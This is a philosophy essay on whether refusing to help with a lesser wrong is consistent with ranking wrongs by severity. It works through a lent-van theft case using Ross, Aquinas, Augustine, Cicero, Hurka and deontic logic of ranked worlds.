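# Refusing to help with lesser wrongs while ranking wrongs by severity

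## What seems inconsistent about refusing to help with a lesser wrong?

Most people rank wrongs by how serious they are. Thomas Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, ranks murder as worse than stealing a car, and stealing a car as worse than breaking a promise to have lunch, and treats this as common sense. Many people who would accept that ranking also refuse to help with wrongs they rank low. For example, they won't drive a shoplifter home or back up a colleague's false expenses claim. Whether these two attitudes are consistent is a question in ethics that draws on moral theology and criminal law, where writers have had to decide how serious an offence is and who besides the offender should be held responsible.

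A small case keeps the question in view. Ana asks Ben to lend her his van so that she can take £500 worth of tools from a neighbour's shed. Ben refuses. Ana points out that Ben himself thinks theft a minor thing next to murder or slavery. Ben agrees, and keeps his keys. The neighbour has not consented, Ana is in no danger or want, and Ben knows what the van is for. Ben accepts these claims:

- Theft is wrong.
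- Theft is much less wrong than murder or slavery.
- Ben should not help Ana with the theft.

The last of these concerns a different act by a different person, since Ana would take the tools and Ben would only lend a van. To conclude anything about Ben from the wrongness of theft, we need a further premise about contributing to what other people do.

### Contradiction, arbitrariness, disproportion

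Ana could mean several things by calling Ben inconsistent, and people who argue like her tend to slide from one to another.

She could mean that his claims contradict each other. "Wrong" means not permitted, and an act either is permitted or it isn't, so no act can be less wrong than another. Hurka expects some present-day philosophers to reason this way, and some Stoics held that all moral wrongs are equal. If they are right, Ben must either withdraw the comparison with murder or admit that by "wrong" he meant something weaker, such as "regrettable", and people often help each other with regrettable things.

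Or she could accept that the claims are consistent but object that Ben's line is arbitrary. Suppose he lent her the van last month for a trip to the coast, knowing that she was breaking a promise to have lunch with her brother. He probably wouldn't object if she wanted to take a single screw from the shed, either. Thomas Aquinas makes a similar allowance for a needle or a quill in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), because people don't consider themselves injured by such small losses and the taker can presume that the owner doesn't mind. Many small steps separate a screw from £500 worth of tools. Ben starts refusing at one of them, and Ana wants to know what is special about it. He could answer her objection either by helping with more wrongs or by helping with fewer.

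The remaining objection is that refusing is out of proportion to so small a wrong. Hurka holds that where wrong acts call for negative responses, more serious wrongs call for stronger ones, such as more guilt, more blame and perhaps more punishment. A refusal looks like a negative response, but it does not obviously come in degrees, since Ben either hands over the keys or keeps them. He would also keep them from a murderer, so he seems to be treating a petty theft as he would a killing, and causing a quarrel with Ana by doing so.

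An answer to one of these charges can leave the others unanswered. A shop that refuses returns after 5.17 on Tuesdays has a consistent but arbitrary rule. A father who bars his son from the house for a month over a stolen biscuit may have an excellent reason for objecting to the theft, but he is still overreacting. The charges also rest on different premises, and two of them conflict. Ana cannot consistently say both that no wrong is smaller than another and that this wrong is too small to justify a refusal, because the disproportion charge depends on the ranking she rejects when she makes the contradiction charge.

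### Duties that other duties can outweigh

An act is *wrong all things considered* if it is impermissible given every reason for and against it. The usual name for one of these reasons, a *prima facie duty*, comes from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). It is a consideration that counts for an act but that a stronger one can outweigh. For example, Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then finding that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He thinks he should break it, but keeping the promise is still a prima facie duty, so he ought to feel some compunction and make it up to the friend.

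Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may be mistaken. He meant a real feature of the situation, one that arises from part of an act's nature, whereas what a person ought to do depends on the act's whole nature. Lending a van to someone who wants one is a kindness, which gives Ben a reason to lend it, but lending it for this errand contributes to an injury to the neighbour, which gives him a reason not to. Ross thought the duty not to injure people more stringent than the duty to benefit them, and said that we would not in general think it justifiable to steal from one person in order to give alms to another. This applies directly to Ana, but it applies to Ben only if helping to injure someone resembles injuring them.

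*Severity*, called "gravity" in older texts, is how serious a wrong is compared with other wrongs. Hurka writes "more seriously wrong" rather than "more wrong" because he concedes that plain wrongness has no degrees.

The *principal* is the person who commits the wrong, here Ana, and the *helper* is the person she asks to contribute, here Ben. Aquinas uses "principal" a little more widely in *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, an article of the *Summa* on who must repay the victim of a theft. He counts the man who orders a theft as a principal ahead of the man who carries it out. Ana fills both roles, so the difference does not matter for her.

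### What refusing leaves undone

Ben could go beyond refusing. He could try to talk Ana out of it, lock the neighbour's shed, ring the police, or cut her off afterwards as a punishment. Each of these needs its own justification, and refusing doesn't commit a person to any of them.

Aquinas draws distinctions of this kind when he works out who owes the victim of a theft repayment. He lists nine ways of sharing in a theft, among them ordering it, advising it, praising the thief's courage, assisting him, keeping silent, and failing to prevent or denounce him. A man who assists a thief must always make restitution. An adviser or flatterer must do so only if the theft probably resulted from what he said. A man who fails to resist or report a thief owes restitution only if his office obliges him to act, as a ruler's does because he is paid to uphold justice. On this scheme, Ben becomes liable for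 the tools if he lends the van. If he refuses and does nothing more, he owes the neighbour nothing, since he holds no office. He might still be at fault for not warning the neighbour, because a person can do wrong without owing repayment. But the scheme shows that one can be strict about assisting and lenient about intervening. So if refusing Ana seems disproportionate only because one imagines Ben also reporting her, the objection is to the report rather than the refusal.

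Theologians later added a distinction between formal cooperation, which joins in the principal's bad will, and material cooperation, which contributes without joining in it.

"Ben refuses, and rightly" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that he *may* refuse or that he *must*. The van is his, so he may decline to lend it for a trivial reason, even to someone moving a sofa. The severity of theft therefore hardly matters to whether he may refuse. The claim that he *must* refuse is stronger, because it implies that he would act wrongly by handing over the keys. The three charges have most force against this stronger claim.

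### Senses of "wrong in itself"

Ben may well explain himself by saying that theft is wrong in itself. That phrase has several meanings, so it does not commit him to letting a child starve rather than steal a stranger's bread, though Ana may take him for a fanatic who would.

Calling an act wrong can mean that it is *wrong by kind*, which is to say wrong because of the sort of act it is and not only because of its results. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that virtue usually lies in a mean between too much and too little, but he exempts some acts whose names already imply badness, such as adultery, theft and murder. He holds that adultery is wrong regardless of the woman or the timing.

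Lawyers more often mean *wrong apart from the law*. William Blackstone, in *Of the Nature of Laws in General*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, puts murder, theft and perjury among the *mala in se*, acts that are evil before any legislature forbids them and no worse afterwards. He contrasts them with *mala prohibita*, acts that are offences only because a statute makes them so. An unqualified person who kills a hare breaks the game laws, but in Blackstone's view his conscience is clear if he submits to the penalty. The line between the two categories is not sharp. Blackstone himself lets the legislature decide when seizing another man's cattle is robbery and when it is a landlord's lawful way of recovering rent. Stuart Green (2016), in *The Conceptual Utility of Malum prohibitum*, argues that the distinction is a matter of degree and that every criminal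 offence has something of both.

The phrase can also mean *wrong without exception*, so that no good result could make the act permissible. Ana reads it this way, as an absolute prohibition. Aristotle invites this reading because he says both that the names "theft" and "murder" already imply something bad and that these acts are always wrong.

But a kind of act can be wrong in itself, whether or not the law forbids it, without being wrong in every case. Ross's broken appointment shows this. An act that breaks a promise has something against it simply because it is that kind of act, even if no law forbids it. Yet Ross rightly breaks the appointment to prevent the accident. An act's kind is only one part of its nature, and other parts may outweigh it. Ross says that no act is "necessarily actually right" just because it falls under some general description, and the same reasoning applies to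 wrongness. Someone may still believe that theft, unlike promise-breaking, is absolutely forbidden, but they will need an argument about theft in particular.

### Aquinas on taking in need

Aquinas keeps the ban on theft free of exceptions by being careful about what counts as theft. He defines it as secretly taking what belongs to another, and he holds that every theft is a sin. In *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need* (question 66, article 7, of the *Summa*'s Second Part of the Second Part), he considers an objection based on Aristotle's list. According to the objection, a starving man may not steal, because theft is wicked in itself and nobody may do what is wicked in itself for a good end.

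Aquinas replies that the starving man does not steal. He holds that material goods exist to meet human needs, and that private property, though a reasonable human addition to natural law, cannot override that purpose. What some people have in superabundance is therefore due to the poor. Ordinarily each owner decides whom to help, because the same goods cannot reach everyone in need. But when a need is manifest and urgent and there is no other remedy, a person may take what he needs, openly or in secret. It becomes his own "by reason of that need", so taking it is not, properly speaking, theft. Someone else may also take it on his behalf. The conditions are strict. Aquinas accepts a church decree that imposes three weeks' penance for stealing through hunger or nakedness, because he reads it as applying to cases where the need was not urgent.

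This can look like a verbal dodge, since it seems more natural to say that the man steals and his hunger justifies it. Bierson and Sigourney (2023), in *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas*, defend Aquinas with a set of cases. Your child will die without a medicine, and the only dose belongs to Grushenka, who just likes looking at it. They assume that you may take it. If the dose belongs to Nikolay, who needs it for his own dying child, you may not. One might explain this by adding up reasons, so that your child's life outweighs a property right, but not a property right and another child's life together. They then change the case to test this explanation. You own the only dose, which would save either child, but yours cannot take it without an antihistamine that Grushenka collects for fun. Taking the antihistamine again sets your child's life against a property right and Nikolay's child's life,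 yet it seems permissible. They conclude that Grushenka's property right does not extend to things she doesn't need and you desperately do.

The argument succeeds against anyone who gives every property right the same weight, but Ross need not do so. He says that a prima facie duty binds more or less strongly depending on the circumstances, and he could hold that Grushenka's claim to a bottle she merely collects is weak. Bierson and Sigourney also admit they are somewhat uneasy about how vague "need" is, and they take no position on whether the ban on theft is absolute.

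The dispute matters little for Ben. If Ana were starving and wanted the van to fetch bread from a neighbour who had plenty, Aquinas and his critics would agree that she could take it, though Aquinas would say the bread had become hers and his critics would call it a justified theft. In fact Ana has no such need of the tools, so Ben can call her plan wrong all things considered without believing that theft is always wrong.

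### Ranking kinds and ranking cases

"Theft is much less wrong than murder or slavery" compares kinds of act. In *Whether schism is a graver sin than unbelief*, Aquinas explains that a sin has one gravity from its kind and another from its circumstances. Because circumstances vary without limit, a general question about which of two sins is graver can only be about their kinds. He considers unbelief graver in kind than schism, but adds that a particular schismatic may sin more gravely than a particular unbeliever because he shows greater contempt or causes more danger.

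Thefts vary especially widely in severity. Stealing the needle is the least serious. Aquinas treats taking by force as robbery, a separate and graver kind of wrong, so Ana would commit a worse sort of wrong if she threatened the neighbour. He even describes kidnapping as "stealing a man", so one thing that people call stealing is close to slavery. Theft's low rank therefore does not show that every theft is minor. Ben has to judge this particular theft, of £500 worth of tools, without violence, from an owner who can presumably replace them. If the neighbour were a joiner who would lose a month's work without the tools, Ana's theft would be graver, even though theft as a kind would still rank below murder.

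## Can one act be less wrong than another and still be wrong?

The Stoics, a philosophical school that began in Athens around 300 BC, held that all wrong actions are equal. If they were right, Ben could not call theft less wrong than murder. Ana would still not get the van, because no wrong would count as minor, and a Stoic would tell Ben to refuse her just as he would refuse a murderer. Ana needs the opposite conclusion, that by ranking theft so far below murder Ben has stopped treating it as wrong. The Stoics' conclusion and the one Ana needs both depend on the assumption that an act cannot be less wrong than another and still be wrong.

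### The Stoic arguments

Cicero defended the Stoic thesis that all wrongs are equal in *Paradoxa Stoicorum*, a book of 46 BC on six Stoic doctrines that most Romans found absurd. In the third essay he argues for this by comparing doing wrong to crossing a line. Once a man has crossed it he has done wrong, and running further adds nothing to the fault. Ana's charge of contradiction uses the same reasoning. Cicero also imagines a pilot who capsizes his ship. The owner loses more if the cargo is gold than if it is straw, but the pilot has steered equally badly in both cases.

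Gerson's essay *Isa Ta Hamartemata* (Greek for "errors are equal") also describes an argument from virtue. The Stoics followed Socrates in thinking that all the virtues are a single knowledge of good and evil. In their view, right actions are equal because they express that knowledge, and wrong actions are equal because they come from lacking it.

Gerson gives the doctrine a sympathetic reading. The Stoics used *hamartema*, their word for an error, for any response that departs from right reason, including terror and distress as well as wicked deeds. A traveller whose path is a few degrees off will miss the city, as will one who sets out in the opposite direction. Likewise, 5 and 6 are equally false answers to "what is 2 + 2?", even though 5 is nearer, and the pupil who says 6 may understand arithmetic better than the one who says 5. The Stoics could still punish people differently, because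 if punishment is meant to reform, a hardened liar might need more of it than a murderer. Gerson also thinks the doctrine was partly meant to shock people into aiming at perfect wisdom, and he notes that later Stoics apparently gave it up when they adopted Plato's view that the soul has several parts.

On this reading, the Stoics were asking whether a person's reason is in order, which is hardly what Ben means by severity. He is comparing how much can be said against a theft with how much can be said against a murder. The arithmetic example even supports him. A cashier who owes £4 in change gives the wrong amount whether she hands over £5 or £400, but the second mistake is much larger.

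### Cicero's replies

Cicero did not hold the thesis himself. Years earlier, when he defended Lucius Murena against a prosecution by the Stoic Cato, he had made fun of the idea that needlessly killing a cockerel is no less wrong than strangling one's father. In *De Finibus*, a dialogue written a year after the *Paradoxa*, Cicero addresses Cato again and says that this time he must argue more precisely.

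Cicero discusses a Stoic argument about a set of out-of-tune lyres. The Stoics said that the lyres are all equally out of tune, and that all offences likewise depart equally from what is right. Cicero replies that "equally" is ambiguous. It can be equally true of every lyre that it is out of tune without them all being out of tune to the same extent. Similarly, every case of avarice is equally a case of avarice, but some are worse than others. This also answers the argument about crossing a line. It is equally true of theft and murder that they are not permitted, but that doesn't settle whether they are wrong to the same degree.

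Cicero then returns to the Stoics' comparison with a pilot. They had argued that a man who beats his parent does no greater wrong than one who beats a slave without cause, just as a pilot who wrecks his ship blunders equally whether it carries gold or straw. Cicero objects that the difference between a parent and a slave matters a great deal to duty, while the cargo has nothing to do with the art of steering. He adds that the comparison fails even for pilots. Every trade requires ordinary prudence as well as skill, so losing a ship through carelessness is a more serious offence when the cargo is gold.

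The first objection is stronger. Someone could resist the second by saying that two equally careless pilots are equally at fault, and one had worse luck with his cargo. Cicero could answer that a prudent pilot takes more care when he knows he is carrying gold, but then the careless pilot's fault depends on what he knew. This difficulty does not arise for Ana, because she knows she is stealing tools rather than killing someone, and the difference between her theft and a murder is therefore not a matter of luck.

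The Stoics also argued that every offence comes from weakness and inconsistency, and that these vices are equally great in all fools, meaning everyone who is not perfectly wise. Cicero denies that the vices are equally great. He does not believe that Lucius Tubulus, a judge notorious for taking bribes, was as weak and inconsistent as Publius Scaevola, on whose motion Tubulus was condemned. He also says that offences vary with the importance of the things they affect, which would hold even if the offenders were equally bad. Elsewhere in the dialogue he points out that if Plato fell short of perfect wisdom, then on the Stoic view he lived no better than the most worthless of men. This does not refute the Stoics, since a determined Stoic would accept it, but few other people would.

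### Augustine's two thieves

Ana might reject the Stoic thesis and agree that wrongs differ in severity, but still treat the lesser ones as acceptable. Augustine discusses this move at length in *To Consentius, Against Lying*, written around 420. Some Catholics wanted to pose as Priscillianists in order to expose members of the sect, which thought it right to hide its beliefs by lying. Augustine thought this was doing evil so that good might come. He argued that if a good purpose could make a lie innocent, it could also make it innocent to rob the rich to feed the poor, or to forge a will so that the money went to someone who would use it to ransom captives.

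Augustine then imagines someone asking whether he thinks every thief is as bad as one who steals out of mercy. "Who would say this?" he replies. A thief who steals from greed is worse than one who steals from pity, but "it does not follow that any is good, because one is worse". In his view, if all theft is sin, people must abstain from all of it.

Augustine ranks sins by both kind and motive. He thinks adultery is a graver kind of sin than theft, and that a merciful motive makes a sin lighter than others of its kind. But he also thinks adultery committed from mercy is graver than theft committed from greed. So a good motive can make a sin less severe, but the act is still wrong and may still be worse than a lighter kind of sin committed from a bad motive. He separates the question of who sins more heavily from the question of whether an act is a sin at all, and says only the second matters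 when people are deciding whether to act. Severity matters afterwards, when others consider whether they have a duty to forgive. Nobody can have had a duty to commit a clear sin, but how someone committed it may affect whether others have a duty to forgive it.

His argument here assumes, without proof, that all theft is sin. An assumption is enough to answer the charge of contradiction, because Ana claimed that Ben could not hold both views even if theft is wrong.

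Later in the same work, Augustine rejects the Stoic view that all sins are equal, since some are great and some small. He also rejects the opposite mistake of calling some sins just. An act is a sin only because it is contrary to justice, so a just sin would be a contradiction. Ana comes close to this second mistake when she treats a small enough wrong as no wrong at all.

The Hebrew midwives, who lied to Pharaoh to save newborn boys, are a hard case for him. He says that God rewarded their kindness and not their lie. He even allows that a person who lies only to help someone, and never to hurt anyone, comes close to righteousness. But he still won't recommend the lie as an example to follow. Many readers will think that the midwives did nothing wrong, and they may be right. Their disagreement with Augustine is about whether every lie is wrong. They can still accept that when an act is wrong,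 being nearly right does not make it permissible. (Whether one may do a small wrong to stop other people doing a greater one is a separate question.)

### "Guilty of all"

Christians also had to explain a Bible verse that sounds Stoic. According to the Letter of James (2:10), whoever keeps the whole law but fails in one point has become guilty of all of it. Read literally, this would make Ana guilty of murder for taking the tools.

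Augustine discussed the verse in Letter 167, which he sent to the biblical scholar Jerome in 415. He argues that the whole law depends on love of God and neighbour, so breaking any one commandment offends against the love on which all of them rest. But people can fall short of that love by more or less, so some sins are graver than others. Augustine compares moral progress to coming out of darkness into light, where a person sees a little better with every step. He prefers this to the Stoic comparison with a drowning man, who cannot breathe until he is out of the water, however near the surface he is. If Augustine is right about James, Ana's theft offends against the love on which the whole law depends, but it does not make her guilty of everything the law forbids.

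Aquinas gave a more general diagnosis in question 73 of the *Summa*'s First Part of the Second Part. The Stoics, he says, thought of sin purely as an absence of right reason. Some absences are total and have no degrees. A man is as dead the day after his death as he is a year later, for example. Other absences leave part of the missing thing behind. A sick man has lost some of his health but not all of it, or he would be dead, so he can be more or less sick. Aquinas thinks sin is like sickness, because the sinner's act keeps some of reason's order and can depart from it by more or less. In the same question he ranks sins by what they concern. As Hurka reports, he puts sins about property, such as theft, below sins against human life, such as murder, and those below sins against God, such as blasphemy.

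The comparison with sickness shows how wrongs can have degrees. It is less helpful with Ana's original complaint, that an act either is permitted or isn't, because there is no sharp point at which a slightly unwell person becomes sick.

### Being over six feet tall

*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* uses height to show how a property can be all-or-nothing and still allow comparisons of degree. Height comes in degrees, but being over six feet tall does not, because a person either is or isn't. We can still ask how far over six feet someone is. A person who is six feet ten is over by much more than a person who is six feet one.

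Hurka treats wrongness as all or nothing, like being over six feet tall. But how seriously wrong an act is has degrees, because it depends both on the act's being wrong and on the features that make it wrong, which vary in strength as Ross's prima facie duties do. He can therefore concede that no act is "more wrong" than another and still rank wrongs by severity.

Cicero's runner fits this account well. Running further does not make it any truer that he has crossed the line, but it does put him further past it. Ana's reasoning is like telling a man who is six feet one that he can't be over six feet because the tallest man alive is much taller. It may be hard to say where the line between right and wrong falls or how to measure the distance from it, and defenders of the scalar view would keep the scale and drop the line. Those are problems with applying the comparison, and they don't make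 it incoherent.

### Four ranked worlds

A comparison can make two claims look consistent when they are not, so a proof is useful. We can prove that claims are consistent by describing one possible arrangement in which they are all true. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with "ought", "forbidden" and "permitted", has a standard way of doing this. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go, from better to worse.

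Consider only whether Ana steals and whether she murders someone. There are four possibilities.

| World | Does Ana steal? | Does Ana murder? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 1 (best) |
| Theft only | Yes | No | 2 |
| Murder only | No | Yes | 3 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 4 (worst) |

We also need rules that connect the ranking to moral words. Rönnedal (2016), in *Transgressions Are Equal, and Right Actions Are Equal*, uses these:

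- An act is forbidden if it does not happen in any of the best worlds.
- An act is obligatory *given a condition* if it happens in all the best worlds where that condition holds.
- Act A is better than act B if at least one world contains A or B, and B does not happen in any of the best worlds that do.

In the best world of all, Ana commits neither theft (T) nor murder (M), so both are forbidden.

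Three worlds contain theft or murder: theft only, murder only, and both. The best of these is theft only, and murder does not happen in it. By the third rule, theft is therefore better than murder, even though both are forbidden.

The second rule also applies to the condition that Ana does at least one of the two, written T ∨ M. The best world where this condition holds is again the one with theft only. So if Ana does at least one of them, she should steal, which is written O[T ∨ M]T. This is a *conditional obligation*, an obligation that applies given some condition, and here the condition is that she does wrong.

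Ben thinks theft is *much* less wrong than murder, and a ranking alone doesn't show how far apart they are. We can represent the distance by scoring the four worlds 0, −1, −1,000 and −1,001. These scores put a large gap between theft and murder but keep the order the same, so every result above still holds.

Ben's third claim, that he should not help Ana, is consistent with the other two. We can split each world in two, according to whether Ben lends the van for the theft. We rank the world where he doesn't lend it and Ana commits neither theft nor murder at the top, and we keep some world with theft and no murder above every world with murder. Lending the van is then forbidden along with theft and murder, and theft is still better than murder.

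This does not prove that any of them is true. Ana could rank the world where she takes the tools as equal to the world where she leaves them in the shed, and then theft would not be forbidden. But she would then be denying that theft is wrong, which Ben could dispute, and no longer showing that he contradicts himself.

### Rönnedal's theorem about refraining

Rönnedal proves in the same logic that if two acts are both forbidden, refraining from one is as good as refraining from the other, which seems to help the Stoics. For example, if stealing an apple and killing your partner are both forbidden, then not stealing the apple is as good as not killing your partner.

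Two things count as equally good if each is true in at least one of the best worlds where either or both are true. Suppose that theft and murder are both forbidden. Then neither happens in the best worlds of all, so Ana refrains from both in those worlds. These worlds are therefore also the best of those where she refrains from at least one. Since she refrains from both in them, refraining from theft and refraining from murder count as equally good.

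Rönnedal spends much of the paper explaining why this result need not be as absurd as it sounds. The theorem concerns whether acts are equally good morally, all things considered. It does not imply that the apple thief and the killer deserve the same blame or punishment, or that their acts have equally bad results. It also does not imply that if a person could avoid only one of the two acts, it would not matter which. The logic rules that out. If it were impossible to avoid both acts, they could not both be forbidden, and if killing were still forbidden, it would follow that she ought to steal the apple.

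The four worlds make the theorem look less strange. Ana refrains from both theft and murder in the same world, the best one. The difference in severity appears when she refrains from only one of them. If she steals but doesn't murder, she is in the second-best world, and if she murders but doesn't steal, she is in the third-best.

The Stoic thesis, however, was that wrong *acts* are equally bad, and Rönnedal shows that the logic does not support this. His counterexample has two worlds, one better than the other. Act A happens only in the worse world, and act B happens in neither. Both are forbidden, since neither happens in the better world. But A is better than B, because the only world that contains either contains A without B. So A and B are not equally bad, and the logic cannot prove that all forbidden acts are. Rönnedal concedes that the ancient evidence suggests the Stoics meant the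 thesis about acts, so they may have been wrong.

The counterexample is valid but a little artificial, because B never happens in it, and under these definitions any possible act is better than an impossible one. Someone who doubts that theft is less bad than murder could fairly ask for a case where both can happen. In the four-world model, Ana can steal or murder, both are forbidden, and theft is still better.

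Rönnedal concludes that there can be degrees of wrongdoing but no degrees of right-doing. There are no degrees of right-doing because the logic permits only what happens in some best world, a rule one might well reject. Under this rule, if giving money to charity is better than keeping it all, then keeping it all is wrong. If giving 10 per cent of one's income is better than giving 5 per cent, then giving 5 per cent is wrong too. Rönnedal accepts that this makes morality much more demanding than most people believe.

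Ben need not accept this. Suppose Ana could spend the afternoon at home or mending the neighbour's fence. Mending the fence is better, but we can draw the line between permissible and wrong acts below both options and above the theft. Theft is then wrong but less bad than murder. This is closer to Hurka's view, in which "over six feet" marks a point on the scale rather than its top.

### The gentle murder

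Ana might now argue from the conditional obligation. Ben has agreed that if she is going to do one or the other, she should steal. She has made up her mind to take the tools, so she is going to do one or the other. She concludes that she should steal, and that if she should, she surely may.

The philosopher James Forrester showed in 1984 that the same reasoning can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that Smith ought not to murder Jones, but that if he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. If Smith does murder Jones, it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. In standard deontic logic, if something ought to happen, whatever it logically requires ought to happen too. Murdering Jones gently requires murdering him, so Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first rule. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, describes this as an attempt to derive a contradiction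 from two apparently innocuous rules and a statement of fact.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* treats the problem about murder as one case of a general difficulty with duties that apply to people who have broken another duty. When logicians translate such duties into standard deontic logic, sets of sentences that seem consistent often become contradictory. But we still need these duties, because it matters what people do after they have done wrong.

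Logicians disagree about which step in Forrester's argument to reject. Some reject the rule about what an obligation logically requires, and others think the argument misreads "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently". Ranking the worlds suggests that the mistake comes earlier, in the step from "if he murders, he ought to do it gently" and "he murders" to "he ought to murder gently". The conditional obligation depends only on the best worlds *where Smith murders Jones*, and in those he does it gently. But his unconditional obligations depend on the best worlds of all, where he doesn't murder anyone. Smith's murdering Jones determines which world is actual, but doesn't change how the worlds rank.

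The same goes for Ana. Suppose she actually commits only the theft. Then she does at least one of the two acts, and given that, she should steal. But theft is still forbidden, because the best world is the one where she does neither. That she should steal rather than murder doesn't mean she is permitted to steal.

If Ana really had no way to avoid doing one or the other, then on Rönnedal's logic she ought to steal, because murder is forbidden. But deciding to steal does not make stealing unavoidable, since she can still go home and do neither.

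We reason this way all the time. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends", which nobody takes as permission to hurt her feelings. Similarly, Ben can tell Ana that if she insists on going to the shed, she should at least go when nobody is there to get hurt. Saying this doesn't mean he agrees that she may go.

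## How is the severity of a wrong measured, and where does wrongness begin?

Ben thinks that theft is *much* less wrong than murder. A ranking shows only which wrong is worse, so he needs some measure of how serious each one is. He also needs to know where on the scale acts start to be wrong, since Ana could accept all his comparisons and still ask why he objects to taking £500 worth of tools but not a single screw.

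### Tests of severity

It is often obvious which of two wrongs is worse. When it isn't, *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* compares them by asking which act calls for more guilt, more blame or harsher punishment.

These tests can mislead because our reactions also depend on the person's state of mind. Suppose two people each steal £500 worth of tools, one for the money and the other because she enjoys upsetting the owner. We would probably blame the second thief more, even though the two thefts may be equally wrong. Hurka says that on some views a bad motive calls for shame, and only the wrong act calls for guilt. Ignorance and duress also affect how much we blame people. So the tests work best when we compare people who acted in similar states of mind.

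Severity can also matter before anyone acts, although Augustine thought otherwise. Hurka discusses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three treatments for a patient. One of the first two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and cures him almost entirely. The doctor should clearly give the third, even though she knows it isn't the best. If she wanted only to minimise her chance of doing the wrong thing, she would gamble on one of the others.

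She does better to minimise the expected seriousness of any wrong she commits. Suppose that giving the nearly perfect treatment when a better one exists is a wrong of seriousness 1, and killing the patient is a wrong of seriousness 100. The safe treatment then has an expected seriousness of 1, and each gamble has an expected seriousness of 50. The result depends on how serious each wrong is, as well as on how the wrongs rank. If the safe treatment hardly worked, so that giving it was a wrong of seriousness 90, either gamble would have a lower expected seriousness. Hurka adds that this method has trouble with acts that are permitted but not required, such as self-defence.

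### Strength, gap and mixture

Hurka holds that a wrong's severity depends on the strength of the prima facie duties involved. If an act violates one duty and fulfils none, its severity is the strength of that duty. Ana's errand is like this, since taking the tools benefits only her.

Many wrong acts also fulfil a duty, though one too weak to justify them. Hurka describes two ways of measuring how wrong such acts are. On the *absolute strength* view, severity depends only on the strength of the violated duty. On the *gap* view, it depends on the strength of the violated duty minus that of the fulfilled one. He also considers a *mixed* view, which gives some weight to each measure. The choice of view can reverse a ranking. Hurka imagines one act that violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, and another that violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The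 first act is more wrong on the absolute strength view, but the second is more wrong on the gap view, because its gap is 5 rather than 4.

| Violates | Fulfils | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The act in the top row is the more serious wrong when severity is measured by absolute strength, but the less serious when it is measured by gap. The mixed view, with equal weights, also ranks this act as more serious, and would rank it as less serious only if absolute strength had less than a fifth of the total weight.

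The gap view gives plausible answers when the duty is to bring about good results. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning, but you save only six because you don't want to miss the start of a television programme. On the absolute strength view, this is as serious a wrong as saving nobody, which can't be right. On the gap view, the severity depends only on the four you left. Hurka warns against measuring the gap as a proportion. Giving a child one sweet when you should give two leaves half the duty undone, and saving six people when you should save ten leaves only two-fifths undone, but nobody thinks the missing sweet is the more serious wrong.

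The gap view does less well with *deontological* duties, which are not about producing good results, such as the duties not to kill or steal. Hurka's main case is a doctor who kills one innocent person and uses the organs to save others. Suppose such a killing is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives. The duty not to kill is then as strong as the duty to save twenty, so we can measure the severity of each killing in lives.

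| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

On the absolute strength view, killing someone to save nineteen people is as serious as killing someone to save nobody. On the gap view, it is only as serious as failing to save one person whom you should have saved. Hurka finds both results hard to accept. He prefers the mixed view for deontological duties and the gap view for duties to produce good results. He admits this is untidy and says he has no decisive argument against using the gap view for everything.

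Brad Cokelet suggested a case to Hurka that applies directly to Ana. Suppose she plans to sell the neighbour's tools to pay a plumber the £500 she owes him. She has a real duty to pay the debt. If that duty has strength 8 and her duty not to steal the tools has strength 10, the theft has a seriousness of 10 by absolute strength, 2 by the gap between the two duties, and 6 on the mixed view with equal weights.

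Hurka's own intuition is that paying the debt hardly makes the theft less serious. The equal mix doesn't fit this intuition very well, since a fall from 10 to 6 is quite large. Giving absolute strength three-quarters of the weight would raise the figure to 8. I doubt anyone can tell from intuition alone which weighting is correct, so the mixed view is less useful as a measure than its numbers make it look. The theft is still wrong on all three views, because the duty it violates is stronger than the duty it fulfils.

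On a theory like Ross's, the same comparison also determines where wrongness begins, because an act becomes wrong when the duties against it outweigh whatever counts in its favour. Nobody has to choose that point, and it can differ between acts. Hurka's mixed view also implies that severity can rise sharply there. In his example, killing one person to save twenty is permissible, but killing one to save nineteen has a severity of 10.5.

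### Kant's perfect duties

In some moral theories, duties don't have strengths. Immanuel Kant tests an act by asking whether everyone could adopt the policy behind it. If the idea of everyone adopting it is self-contradictory, the act violates what he calls a perfect duty. For example, if everyone made lying promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and lying promises would be impossible.

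A situation either contradicts itself or it doesn't, so it seems to follow that all violations of perfect duties are equally wrong, a point Hurka credits to Calder's *Kant and Degrees of Wrongness* (2005). A lying promise to have lunch would then be as serious as murder. Kant's ban on treating people *merely* as means has the same problem, because a person who treats someone even slightly as an end is not treating them merely as a means.

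A Kantian could drop the word "merely" from the principle that it is wrong to treat others merely as means. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, suggests a revised principle on which an act is wrong to the extent that it treats others as means. Ana's theft would then be less wrong if she conceded something to what her neighbour wants, perhaps by leaving the tools he uses most. But people treat each other partly as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, and the revised principle seems to make that slightly wrong. This is presumably why Kant included "merely".

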